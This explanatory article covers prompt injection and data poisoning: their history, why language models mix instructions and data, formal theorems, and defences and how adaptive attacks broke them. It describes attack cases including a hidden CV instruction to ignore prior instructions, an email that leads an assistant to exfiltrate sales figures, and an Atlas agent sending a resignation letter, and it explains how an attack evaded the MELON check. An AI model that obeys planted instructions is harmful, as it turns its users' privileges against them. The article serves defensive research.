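# Prompt injection and data poisoning: why the threat is expected to outlast today's language models, and why it is hard to rule out when AI agents work together

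## What are prompt injection and data poisoning?

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on AI systems that work through the material a system takes in. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the system reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the system carries them out although neither its user nor its operator asked for that. In data poisoning, someone adds or alters examples in the data a system learns from, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because writing a page that the system will later read or learn from can be enough.

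### How a language model takes in text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as short pieces called tokens, often words or parts of words. It predicts which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text, and predicts again. The text it starts from is called the prompt, and usually several people contribute to it. The developer of a product writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software places first, and the user's request follows. The software may then add documents, search results or emails that it has fetched for that request.

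All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding software has the model summarise everything so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described this step in a September 2026 post.

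A model is trained in stages before it is used. In pretraining, it learns general patterns from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, such as examples of good answers to questions. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the context window. Data poisoning affects the parameters by tampering with the training data, whereas prompt injection works through text placed in the context window.

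On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers extend it with tools, which are programs it can call, such as a search engine, a shell (a command line for running programs) or an email account. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the model's context window. An agent is a model that uses tools in this way over several steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents pass messages, files or tasks to one another. For example, one agent might collect web pages and take notes, another might write code from those notes, and a third might review the code. What one agent writes therefore becomes part of another agent's prompt.

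### Prompt injection

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, it has treated data as an instruction. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, and the recruiter may see only a favourable score. Willison remarked in July 2026 that job applicants were by then hiding such text in their applications, in white on a white background.

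The CV is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and instead puts instructions in something the system processes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. For example, a developer might build a translation service by combining an instruction to translate with whatever the user enters. If a user enters a new instruction instead of a sentence to translate, the system may follow it at the developer's expense. In indirect injection, the victim can be an innocent user.

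The harm an attack can do depends on the system's privileges, meaning what it may read, change or send. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison contrasts a translation app that starts talking like a pirate, which hurts nobody, with a personal assistant that can search and send its owner's email. A stranger could email the owner a request to send the latest sales figures to an outside address. If the owner then tells the assistant to deal with the inbox and it follows the stranger's request, it has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

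Attackers have many ways to get such text in front of a model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, sorted them by how the text arrives:

- An attacker can leave it where a search is likely to find it, on a website or in a code repository, and use the usual tricks of search ranking to push the page up.
- An attacker can send it, most simply by email.
- A user can carry it in, by copying a passage from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot.

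They also described ways to hide the planted instructions. A short instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or an attacker can put the instructions in an image. When they tested Microsoft's Edge browser, whose sidebar let the Bing chatbot read the open page, the chatbot followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

Injection can happen without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks, describes a scenario in which a company puts an instruction into a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by asking a model to improve a CV for that job. Willison had a similar accident with a program that answered questions from his own software's documentation. The program used retrieval-augmented generation,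 which searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The documentation included a sample prompt asking a model to play a witty gerbil. When someone asked about the meaning of life, the search returned the sample, and the model answered as a gerbil.

Not every attack that tricks an agent is prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unpack an archive and then run ordinary-looking code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. He said this worked 80% of the time. Willison first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was something else, because the model had not followed a planted instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack". The damage may be the same, but a defence that looks only for planted instructions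 would miss it.

### Jailbreaking is a different problem

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules, for example by wrapping a request for a dangerous recipe in a bedtime story. Willison, who coined the term, has objected to this usage since 2024. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text in one prompt. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect injection comes from a third party who misdirects a system working for the user, so the user is the one who needs protecting.

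The distinction matters in practice because a filter trained on known jailbreaks looks for objectionable content, and a request to forward the latest sales figures contains none. The request would be legitimate if the mailbox's owner had written it. It is an attack because someone else did, and the wording may not reveal that.

The categories overlap. Many chat products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the system prompt can also jailbreak the product, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat filters meant to catch injections. Terminology also varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under "direct prompting attacks", meaning attacks by the system's primary user, and treats indirect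 injection separately. A success rate for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these attacks the testers counted.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning by the attacker's control over part of the training data. One of their examples comes from image recognition and can be illustrated with road signs. Suppose a company trains a model to recognize road signs, and an attacker adds some photographs to the training data. Each shows a stop sign with a small square of white pixels in the corner and is labeled "speed limit". The model learns what a stop sign looks like from the thousands of clean photographs, but it also learns from the doctored ones that a white square means "speed limit". It passes the company's tests because the test photographs have no white squares. Later, anyone who adds such a square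 to a picture of a stop sign can make the model misread it.

The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the white square is its trigger. In a language model, the trigger could be a word or phrase, and the behaviour could be anything the model can do with text, such as writing code with a security hole. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. A common one would set off the behaviour so often that the model's ordinary performance would suffer and users would become suspicious.

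Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. The attacker may only want to make the model worse for everyone, or to change its answers on a few chosen inputs. Attackers who can edit a model's parameters directly don't need training data, and Vassilev and colleagues treat this kind of attack separately, as model poisoning.

Writers sometimes also use the word "poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training. For example, if someone plants a document in a collection that a model searches when it answers questions, they may call the collection a poisoned knowledge base. The document doesn't change the model's parameters, and removing it removes the effect. If the document contains instructions for the model, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection.

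### The two attacks side by side

| | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the system is in use, or ahead of a task that will bring it to the planted text | Before or during training, perhaps long before anyone uses the model |
| What the attacker must be able to write to | Something the system will read on the job: a web page, an email, a file, a tool result | Something the trainers will collect: public web pages, a shared dataset, examples for fine-tuning |
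| How long the effect lasts | As long as the text stays in the context window, or longer if it reaches a file or the agent's stored memory | As long as the model remains in use, unless further training removes it |
| Who can notice | The user, if the text is visible; the operator, if the system logs what the model read | Whoever checks the data before training; afterwards, someone who tests for the behaviour or happens on the trigger |

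In both prompt injection and data poisoning, someone with no authority over the system writes text that the system will follow or learn from. Operators cannot simply block text from outsiders, because much of these systems' purpose is to read other people's emails and web pages, and a model pretrained on the web has already learned from text by millions of strangers.

Greshake and colleagues compared prompt injection with backdoor attacks on language models and judged that injection takes less technical skill, less money, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. An attacker can often test a hostile web page on a public chatbot within hours of writing it, and reword it until it works. Someone who plants text on the web to poison a model must guess what the trainers will collect, and may wait months to learn whether it worked. A successful poisoning attack has wider reach, though,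 because a single backdoor is present wherever the model is used.

### Where the attacks came from

Data poisoning is much older than prompt injection. Researchers were corrupting the training data of spam filters and other simple classifiers years before anyone built products on language models. A spam filter learns from past mail which words mark a message as junk. A spammer can therefore send junk full of ordinary words, and a filter that trains on it will begin to discard legitimate mail, until its owner switches it off. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues lists data poisoning for both such predictive systems and later generative systems.

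On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that order and output something else, and the model did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks the model must not fall for, but the model still followed the instruction in the text. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which words typed into a web form run as a database command. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

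These early attacks were direct, meaning that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in 2023, as companies were connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and against test applications built on GPT-4, and described what an attacker might do, such as steal data, produce false summaries, or send an email that makes an assistant forward copies of it to other people. Much of this already worked on products then in use. They treated some other kinds of intrusion, through automated systems that run with little oversight, as future risks. Agents with access to a shell and a mailbox are now ordinary products.

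Crude injections like those of 2022 have become much less effective. Willison wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' training against injection seemed to make such attacks much harder to carry out, but he still advised against any production system in which a successful one could do irreversible damage. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, dated 3 August and reproduced by the software vendor Respan, still ranks prompt injection first.

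## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, and it runs the same computation on all of them. Software can label the parts, and training can teach the model to treat them differently, but nothing in an ordinary model forces it to. It is harder to say whether a model could ever learn the distinction well enough to be relied on. Two mathematical papers from 2026 do not prove that this is impossible, although they at first appear to.

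### How three texts become one sequence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The developer's system prompt tells the model to summarise pages, and to send email only when the user asks. The user's request follows the system prompt. The model calls a tool to fetch the page, and the software adds the page's text below the request. The page's owner has hidden a sentence in that text asking for the user's files.

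The software joins these texts and puts a role marker in front of each, a special token that identifies the text as a system prompt, a user's message or a tool result. A program called a tokenizer then turns the combined text into a list of numbers, one per token. If the system prompt has 200 tokens, the request 20 and the page 3,000, the model receives 3,220 numbers plus a few for the markers.

The model looks up each number in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. The table has one entry per token, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the system prompt and in the hidden sentence.

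The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) write the raw weight between positions i and j as h<sub>i</sub>·h<sub>j</sub>/√d, where h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> are the vectors at those positions and d is the number of entries in each. The formula depends on what the vectors contain and has no term for who wrote the text. Models also encode each token's position in the sequence, but position does not determine who wrote the token. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, which may begin a summary or a tool call.

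Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the attention update into a sum over trusted positions and a sum over untrusted ones, which include the page's text. The untrusted sum can't always be zero, because the model needs that text to summarise the page.

Role markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that an early model might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it was only continuing the text. Users got answers by labelling lines of text "User:" and "Assistant:". Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens and trained models to give the system prompt more authority than the user and to treat tool results only as information.

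A role marker is a token with an embedding, and it influences the rest of the sequence through the same attention step as any other token. The model follows it only to the extent that it was trained to. Pant and colleagues add that an outsider can forge markers by writing them into a page. Carefully written software can prevent this by ensuring that only it can insert real markers, but an attacker may not need to forge any.

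### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Database commands also get mixed with outside text, but programmers have largely solved the problem there. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into the text of an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection. A program can prevent it with a parameterised query, which has an empty slot where the name should go. The database works out the structure of the command first, then puts the visitor's text into the slot as a value. Even if the visitor typed SQL, the database only compares it with the names it holds. David C of the NCSC says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

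A language model has no stage at which the command is complete and only data remains to be added. A developer can put tags around a web page in the prompt, but the model processes the text inside them in the same way as everything else. David C describes a model as only predicting the next token. He regards detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions, and highlighting which text is data as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it.

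David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having it check the requester's own permissions before it acts. But a model that reads CVs for a recruiter has to work out who is asking for what from text that the candidate partly wrote. He concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

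This argument shows that nothing enforces the boundary, but a model might still learn one. Next-token prediction has no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet models seldom mix them up. But an attacker can keep rewording a page until it passes for a user's request, whereas nobody gains much by passing off a French sentence as English. David C sees "a good chance" that no one will ever properly fix prompt injection, though he doesn't rule out a fix.

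### How models work out who is speaking

Ye and colleagues used a probe to look inside models for the cues the models use. A probe is a small classifier that takes the vector at one position inside a model and estimates the role of the text there. In real conversations, role and style go together. Users ask questions, while the reasoning a model writes before its answer reads like someone thinking aloud, and this reasoning has its own role. A probe trained on conversations might therefore learn style instead of role. To avoid that, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, so that only the markers differed.

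They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all markers removed, the average was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the average was still 85%, and the probability of the reasoning being user text was only 2%.

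In a larger test that was closer to an indirect injection, users' messages from 200 real conversations were placed inside tool markers and given to four models. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In these models, text that sounded like a user's had much the same internal representation as text with a user's marker.

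They also tested whether this affected an agent's behaviour. They asked the agent to summarise web pages in which they had planted the same command, to upload a secret file. Only the words around the command varied, across 212 templates, some of which stated in plain text that the user had written what followed. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe's user score for the command was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Since the command never changed, its content cannot explain the difference. The relation also held after they controlled for the role each template claimed.

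Style alone could also determine whether an attack worked. In a jailbreaking test, researchers added invented reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests. The attack succeeded in 61% of attempts, but only 10% after another model reworded the same reasoning to remove that style. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the merits of the argument had no effect on the models' responses.

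Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. This resistance fails when an attacker finds new wording. It can also affect legitimate users, because a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as attacks may refuse such a request from its own user. But the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and could detect only linear patterns, so the largest commercial models may track sources better.

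### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues try to turn the difficulty into a theorem. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a vector inside a model, whether the text behind it came from a trusted source. Trusted text produces one distribution of vectors and untrusted text another. The total variation distance between them, TV, runs from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For an observer who sees one vector, equally likely to come from either distribution, the lowest achievable error rate is

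½(1 − TV).

If TV is 0, the observer can only guess and is wrong half the time. If TV is 0.98, the error rate is 1%. It reaches zero only when TV is 1.

The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether TV is below 1 in a real model. It must be below 1 for the input embeddings, because trusted and untrusted text share words and the same word has the same embedding. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts, depending on the tokenizer, also appeared in the messages. This is a weak result, because nobody could tell who wrote a word like "the" from the word alone.

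The vectors that matter are those in later layers, which contain information from the surrounding text and its role markers. The paper assumes that the distributions overlap for these vectors (Assumption 3) but does not prove it.

Pant and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that a model whose vectors never overlapped could not process user input in the same space as instructions. That does not follow, because one direction in the space could record the source while the others carry the meaning. They also compared 300 passages from system prompts with 300 from user messages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger when two distributions are further apart, rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But unlike TV, this statistic can be low for two distributions that lie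 close together without overlapping at all. Part of the gap may also reflect subject matter, since the passages themselves differed.

Ordinary models can carry information about a text's role. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes to classify tokens as instruction or data in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to rule out shortcuts such as telltale words. After several layers, the probes reliably separated the two, even in a model with the standard architecture. But the work by Ye and colleagues suggests that an attacker who chooses the wording can push planted text a long way towards the trusted side. Pant and colleagues derive a version of their bound for an attacker who chooses text to make TV as small as possible. They expect TV to fall as the attacker's budget grows, but have not proved it.

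The rest of their argument is about training. A request has endless variants, including paraphrases, translations and odd encodings. Developers can train a model on only finitely many of them, and correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others. This much is sound, but the last step of the proof goes from "not guaranteed" to "fails", even though a model may well behave correctly on an input that nobody has tested.

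The property in the theorem also differs from resistance to prompt injection. Pant and colleagues require that untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory. An assistant that forwarded the sales figures whenever any email asked, in any wording, would meet this requirement. In their experiment, they tried five attack techniques on two small open models, and neither model obeyed. The replies did change in length and framing. They say this shows that the planted text affected the computation, but that it does not strictly violate their requirement.

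*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. If a system decides from content alone whether text is a command, an attacker could write some text that has a non-zero probability of passing as one. The paper only sketches a proof, and it acknowledges that separating instructions from data may still work in practice. The attacker's chance of success could also be very small, since a language model gives some probability to almost any output.

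### The defence trilemma

Instead of changing the model, a developer could put a program in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts into harmless ones. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a wrapper cannot have all of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

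They assume that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. A continuous function f gives each prompt a harm score, and a prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold.

In the simplest, one-dimensional case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score is f(x) = x, and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The wrapper D must leave the safe prompts 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5 and D is continuous, so D(0.5) must equal 0.5. That score is not below the threshold, so the wrapper has failed to make every prompt safe.

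The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves a score of 0.3 unchanged and lowers 0.8 to 0.5. After rewriting, no prompt scores above the threshold of 0.5, and every prompt that started above it lands exactly on it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the failure in their theorem is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is benign. A developer can meet this condition by setting the threshold slightly below the level at which real harm begins.

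They also prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. It needs an extra condition:

G > ℓ(K + 1).

Here G is the rate at which harm rises at the threshold, K bounds the factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the harm score changes in the directions the wrapper moves prompts. Consider a prompt at a small distance r from a prompt on the threshold that the wrapper leaves unchanged. The wrapper can move the nearby prompt by at most (K + 1)r, so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. If the nearby prompt lies in the direction of steepest increase, its score is about Gr above the threshold. When G is greater than ℓ(K + 1), the wrapper cannot bring that score back down to the threshold.

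In the one-dimensional case, G is 1, and any wrapper that changes a prompt has ℓ = 1 because the score and the position are the same number. The condition then requires 1 > K + 1, which is impossible because K cannot be negative. The stronger theorem therefore does not apply to min(x, 0.5). It matters when harm rises steeply in one direction while the wrapper moves prompts mostly in another.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem on a map of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old OpenAI model. The map arranged prompts by how indirectly they asked for something harmful and how much authority they invoked. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. The researchers built a smooth wrapper that moved each prompt at 89.5 degrees to the direction that would reduce harm fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, and 65 other cells were also unsafe. This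 result agrees with the theorem, but the wrapper was designed to reduce harm very little. On the same map, a cruder, discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts by up to eight cells left no cells unsafe.

Blocking avoids the trilemma in the same way. In the one-dimensional case, a defence that sends every x of 0.5 or more to 0 leaves safe prompts alone and makes everything safe. The theorem does not apply because this defence is discontinuous at 0.5. Many real filters also reject anything that scores above a cut-off, and since prompts consist of separate tokens, there is no natural reason for a defence to be continuous. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a wrapper with the other two properties must turn some different prompts into the same one. Few developers would object to a filter that does this by replacing many attacks with one refusal.

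The theorems also do not cover retraining, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output or review by people. Bhatt and colleagues verified their proofs in Lean, a system for checking mathematics by computer, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. That check does not establish whether deployed defences satisfy the assumptions. For an indirect injection, the score is the harder problem, because a score based on wording alone cannot distinguish a stranger's request for the sales figures from the mailbox owner's.

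### Building the source into the model

Several research groups have tried to give the model the missing information about where each passage came from. The software usually has a record of whether the source was the system prompt, the user or a tool, and it can pass that to the model as a label that no one can alter by writing text.

ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues, changes the embedding vectors of data tokens but not those of instruction tokens. It groups the numbers in each data token's vector into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" therefore has a different vector in a web page than in a request, from the model's first layer onward. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary examples, without showing them any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data,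 and counted how often a model followed it in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models without the rotation.

With ASIDE, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. But on StruQ, a standard set of indirect injections, familiar attacks still succeeded in 28% of cases on average, down from 46%, and less familiar ones in 36%, down from 45%. Success rates for the familiar attacks ranged from 8% on Qwen 3 8B to 44% on Llama 2 7B. A model can therefore accurately represent which text is data and still follow an instruction in it. This matters for the inseparability theorem because Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation they consider necessary.

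Zhang and colleagues also let the label affect attention. Their software sorts tokens into four classes: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input and outside content. They add a learned vector for each class to the embeddings, and a learned term to the attention formula that reduces the weight the model's own output gives to outside content. They argue that labels alone are not enough because a model must first learn what a label implies, and later steps in the computation can weaken the label's effect. In their own tests, they report attack success near zero on four sets of indirect injections, and robustness to attackers who know the model's parameters.

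*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with ASIDE, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds small controls called gates. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate attention weights and tend to do different jobs. A gate multiplies a head's attention to untrusted tokens by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If a head gives equal weight to a trusted and an untrusted token, and the gate multiplies the untrusted token's weight by 0.1, the shares become about 91% and 9%. Heads that help the model follow instructions can therefore give untrusted text little weight, while other heads still attend to it. The gates add 18,432 parameters to gpt-oss-20b, which has about 21 billion.

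Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with adaptive attacks. In one, a second language model learned by trial and error to write better injections. Its best version succeeded on 97% of test goals against the unprotected gpt-oss-20b, and on 10% against the gated model. The gated model may be more vulnerable than this result suggests, because the attacker trained against it succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with access to the parameters still reached 50% success against the gates, using about three times as much computation. They also found that ASIDE worked poorly with tools, completing only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. Zverev and colleagues had designed and tested ASIDE for single exchanges.

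All these methods depend on labels that record how a text arrived, which doesn't always show who wrote it. If a user copies a passage from a hostile website into the chat, the software will label it as the user's. Shilov and colleagues normally treat the model's own output as trusted, so if the model repeats an instruction from a web page in its summary, the instruction would lose its untrusted label. Some tasks also have no clear boundary between instructions and data, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide in a file.

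Separating instructions from data also does not protect an agent from false information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem, "if attainable", and points out that an agent which obeys no outside instruction can still take harmful values from outside data. If a forged invoice shows the attacker's account number, an agent that follows its user's order to pay the bill will send the money to the attacker.

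### What is proved, and for which systems

Nobody has proved that every language model must obey some injected instruction. The existing proofs apply to particular designs and mostly show that security can't be guaranteed. The argument that attacks will keep succeeding is based on experiments.

| Design | Proved | Plausible, but not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with one embedding table and role markers | Correct behaviour on its training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on every other wording | A determined attacker can always find a wording that works |
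| Wrapper that rewrites prompts continuously and leaves safe ones unchanged | At least one prompt stays exactly at the threshold; a whole region stays above it if harm rises steeply enough | Rewriting programs in real use meet these conditions |
| Filter that blocks prompts | The continuous trilemma does not apply | Attackers can reword an injection until the filter misses it |
| Model with source labels in its embeddings or attention | No general result; Pant and colleagues exclude designs that strictly enforce separation | Better versions will make attacks rare; those tested with access to the parameters have not all held |
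| Permission checks outside the model | Neither theorem applies | The checks can limit the damage even when the model follows an injection |

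## Do more capable models resist prompt injection better?

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors, according to both companies' tests. Most of the gain seems to come from training against injections, since general ability alone predicts resistance poorly. Attackers who can keep revising their text still get through on some tasks. Published attack success rates are defined so differently that the same model can have a rate of 0.5% on one measure and 63% on another.

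### How developers make a model more resistant

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and to treat tool results only as information. The developer trains the model on conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the right one.

Adversarial training uses injections that have already worked against the model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the model does on a task with no injection, then trains it to take the same actions when an injection is present. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

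Both can make an agent too cautious. A model can resist a jailbreak by refusing, but if an agent stops work whenever an email looks suspicious, anyone with the address can halt it. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before adversarial training and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the method and the attacks in the training data.

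Other defences don't change the model's parameters. Spotlighting adds markers that set trusted text apart from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. A developer can also use a classifier, usually a much smaller model, to block text that looks like an injection before it reaches the agent. Companies tend to combine these defences. Microsoft uses spotlighting, hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

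### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only on old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, attacking each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

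They used four methods, and in each the attacker proposes some text, observes the result and revises:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording should help. It was the least reliable of the automated methods.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second language model to write injections, rewarding it when they work.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidate injections, has a language model vary the best ones, and discards the rest.
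- In human red-teaming, people try to break the system by hand. Over 500 took part in an online competition.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO (for jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | 100% |
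| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

On AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE using the attack set from StruQ, a training method.

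The classifiers failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, such as a new policy that required deleting a file. A classifier strict enough to catch these would also block a lot of legitimate text.

MELON illustrates how knowing the details of a defence can help an attacker. This defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. Once the search attack had a description of this scheme, it soon found injections that told the agent not to make the malicious call when it was only summarising, so that the two runs would not match.

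On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human participants succeeded in every case and the search attack in 69%. A defence that stops an automated attack can therefore still fail against someone with a new idea. The result does not show that a typical person beats the program, because it compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also warn that the rates are not comparable between defences, which they tested on different tasks. Most of the defences were research methods or add-on filters, and the models underneath are now at least a year old. Newer models may do better, particularly if developers trained them against an attacker that kept producing new attacks during training.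 The paper draws this lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where only that kind of training gave real robustness and training on a fixed set of attacks failed.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI does something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent.

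While it is still reasoning, the attacking model can send a draft injection to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on content containing the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent ignored the draft, the attacking model can use the record to see why, revise the draft and run the simulation again. It repeats this several times before committing to a final version, and the outcome determines its reward.

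In one case, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email during the task, treated its contents as an instruction, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI announced that it had already released one such version to all Atlas users. The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, and some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Unlike real attackers, it can read the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage.

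The post gives no success rates, so it does not show how much the retraining helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google likewise wrote, about its Workspace products, that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves once and then stops working on.

An automated attacker can also succeed thousands of times without discovering much. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported, based on the PIPETTE paper by He and colleagues, that agents retrained on a larger collection of injections became easier to hijack.

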